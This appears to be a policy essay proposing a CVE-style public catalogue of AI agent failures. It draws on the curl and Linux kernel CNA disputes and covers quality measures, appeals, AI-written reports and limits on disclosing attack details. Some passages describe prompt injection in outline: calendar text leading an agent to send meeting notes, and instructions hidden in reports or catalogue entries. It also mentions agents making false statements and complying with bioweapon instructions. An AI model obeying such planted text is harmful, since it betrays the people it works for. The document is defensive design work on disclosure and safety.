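The CVE Consumer Working Group's draft *CVE Data Quality Assessment Framework* starts with the tasks people do with CVE records and works out what information each task needs. The group's *Development Process and Validation Gates* explains that a record's weakness type can be missing, too vague to use, or wrong. Counting filled-in fields detects only missing types, and a CNA would even score higher for filling a blank with a broad weakness type.

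An agent catalogue could publish a few measures every quarter, starting with its first. Each can mislead in its own way:

| Measure | Why publish it | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Share of records that identify the model and scaffold | An operator needs both to tell whether a case applies | Assigners may enter a guess instead of "unknown" |
| Median time from report to publication | Slow editors leave other operators unwarned | Editors may publish easy reports first |
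| Share of records that someone later corrected | Frequent corrections suggest careless work | A catalogue that never checks old records scores best |
| Agreement between two coders on a random sample | It tests whether people apply entries the same way | Coders can agree on an entry that is too broad |

Developers will be asked to disclose their own failures to this catalogue, and they could fairly object if its editors hid theirs. That is a reason to publish such figures early, even though a new catalogue will look bad in its first year and a funder may compare it unfavourably with one that publishes nothing.

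### Who may assign a number, and who may object

The CVE Program accepts software makers, open-source projects, researchers, national response teams and bug bounty companies as CNAs. A software maker that is a CNA normally has the first chance to assign a CVE ID to a flaw in its own product. Anyone who disputes a record goes first to the CNA responsible for it, and can then appeal to the Root above that CNA and finally to a top-level Root.

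The curl project had no such role when it ran into trouble in 2023. Curl is a free program for transferring data over the internet, and its `--retry-delay` option sets how many seconds it waits before retrying a failed transfer. The program multiplies this number by 1,000 to convert it to milliseconds. If the result is too large for the space reserved for it, curl may wait much less time than the user asked. Where that space is 32 bits, this can happen with delays of about 25 days or more.

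Someone reported a bug in curl in 2019, and the developers fixed it that year as an ordinary bug. In August 2023 it appeared in the CVE list as CVE-2020-19909, though no one had consulted them. The NVD scored it 9.8 out of 10 for severity, the same as the MOVEit flaw. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, protested that it wasn't a security problem and asked MITRE to reject the record. MITRE kept it but marked it as disputed, and the NVD lowered its score to 3.3.

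MITRE could argue that a program that retries far too soon could in theory overload somebody else's server, and that a CVE record doesn't have to describe a serious flaw. But a user would first have to ask curl to wait for weeks before retrying, which hardly anyone does, and meanwhile companies' scanners were reporting a critical vulnerability to administrators. The appeal was also weak by design, because MITRE had assigned the number as the CNA of last resort and also decided whether to withdraw it.

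In January 2024 the curl project became a CNA, which gave it control over new CVE numbers for its own code. The Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, followed in February. Unlike curl's developers, the kernel's developers assign a CVE number to any fix that might matter for security. They argue that almost any kernel bug might let an attacker in, and that it is often impossible to tell, when fixing a bug, whether it could. They issued thousands of numbers within their first year.

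The Linux kernel developers' argument has some merit. The same kernel runs in phones, power stations and supercomputers, so they can't know which bugs are dangerous in each. They advise everybody to install all the fixes in a stable release instead of choosing among them. But many companies have contracts or internal rules that require someone to assess every CVE record, and some can't update a machine whenever a new kernel comes out. These companies have to work through thousands of records without severity scores, which makes the few urgent ones hard to find. An outsider who thinks a bug shouldn't have a CVE number has to convince the maintainers of the affected part of the kernel.

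An outsider issued a CVE number for curl that the people who knew the code rejected. The Linux kernel's developers issue their own CVE numbers, but they issue more than many users can handle. AI developers would be more likely to issue too few because, unlike the kernel's developers, they have sales to lose.

Developers should still have the first chance to assign numbers for their own agents. They usually have facts that outsiders lack, and they can spot a report that describes normal behaviour. But they should have a deadline, perhaps ten working days, after which the editors can assign a number. The record should show who assigned it. If a developer scans millions of sessions and finds the same false statement 3,000 times, the counting rule proposed earlier makes this one entry for that product, with 3,000 supporting cases, so the Linux problem needn't arise.

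The appeal should go to people who had no part in the original decision. A panel of three could include one person who has developed agents, one who operates them and one who has done neither. Appeals should be open to the developer, the operator, the person who sent in the report and anyone the agent affected, such as the Philadelphia police in the case of the false tip.

The record should stay public during an appeal, with a "disputed" tag and the developer's reply beside it. A developer could reasonably object that a false accusation does most of its damage in the first week, but hiding the record would give every developer a reason to appeal, including those who expected to lose. The panel should decide within 30 days and give written reasons. If it upholds the appeal, the correction should be as prominent as the original entry.

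### Reports written by AI

Curl's developers stopped paying for security reports in January 2026, largely because people kept sending them plausible AI-written reports of flaws that didn't exist. But AI tools have also found real flaws in curl, and the CVE pilot exists because AI companies now find so many flaws.

An agent catalogue can expect both kinds of report. If someone's program submits 2,000 reports overnight and an editor needs 20 minutes to reject each one, genuine reports will wait behind 667 hours of work, or almost 17 working weeks.

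The editors should judge a report by its evidence, whether a person or an AI wrote it. A ban on AI-written reports would be hard to enforce. It would also exclude some of the best evidence, since only software can read millions of agent sessions, as Anthropic's search for incidents showed, and it would shut out many people who use AI to write in a language they don't know well. Each report should include a log or other record of what the agent did, the number of runs if somebody tried to reproduce it, and the name of a person or organisation responsible for the report. A new submitter could have at most ten reports waiting for review, and the limit could rise once most of their reports have proved sound.

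These conditions would put off some honest people. A pensioner whose agent emailed the wrong relative may not have a log or know how to get one. The editors should accept a single report like hers even if it contains almost no detail, and apply the stricter conditions to anyone who sends reports in bulk.

The editors will probably want an AI model to sort incoming reports, and it could save them weeks of checking for duplicates. But many reports about hidden instructions will include examples of them, and some people may hide instructions in a report specifically to get it accepted. The model should therefore be able to suggest decisions but not to publish, delete or send anything.

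### Details that could help an attacker

Some agent failures stay dangerous to describe because no fix fully removes them. If a researcher finds a sentence that makes five different agents ignore their safeguards, anyone who reads it can copy it.

There are good reasons to publish such details anyway. Operators can test their own agents only if they know what to test with. Other researchers can't check a secret claim, so a mistaken entry could survive for years. Attackers may also have found the sentence already, in which case secrecy mainly hurts defenders. CVE has shown that a public list can work despite some of this risk, partly because a record needs only a short description, not a working attack.

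The public entry could do the same. It might explain that text in a calendar invitation made the agent send meeting notes, that requiring approval for new recipients would have stopped it, and that the attack worked in 31 of 200 runs. An operator could act on that without seeing the exact text of the attack. That text would go to the affected developers at once, and to testers who had agreed to conditions on its use.

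The editors have to choose those testers, which gives them an uncomfortable amount of power. Large security firms will qualify easily, but independent researchers, who find many of the flaws, may not. Published criteria and the appeal panel would help. Attackers would also want to steal a collection of working attacks, so the editors should keep as few as possible and leave the rest with the people who reported them.

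They can do this and still check the evidence later. The reporter puts the exact wording into a file with a long random number and calculates the file's cryptographic hash, a short code that changes completely if anyone alters the file. The catalogue publishes only the hash. When the reporter releases the file, anyone can recalculate the hash and confirm that the wording is the original. The random number prevents people from finding the wording by testing likely sentences against the hash.

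The editors should review each restriction at a fixed interval, perhaps every six months, and lift it once the details are widely known or no longer work on current models. Some content should stay out of the catalogue permanently, such as instructions an agent wrote for making a biological weapon. In these cases, the entry need only record that the agent complied and which safeguard failed.

Agents will read the catalogue too. A SQL injection string printed on a web page does nothing to the person who reads it, but a hidden instruction quoted in full might work on an agent that a security analyst has asked to summarise the latest entries. The editors should therefore keep the instruction's wording in a file separate from the entry's page, which agents don't open by default, even when the wording is no longer secret.
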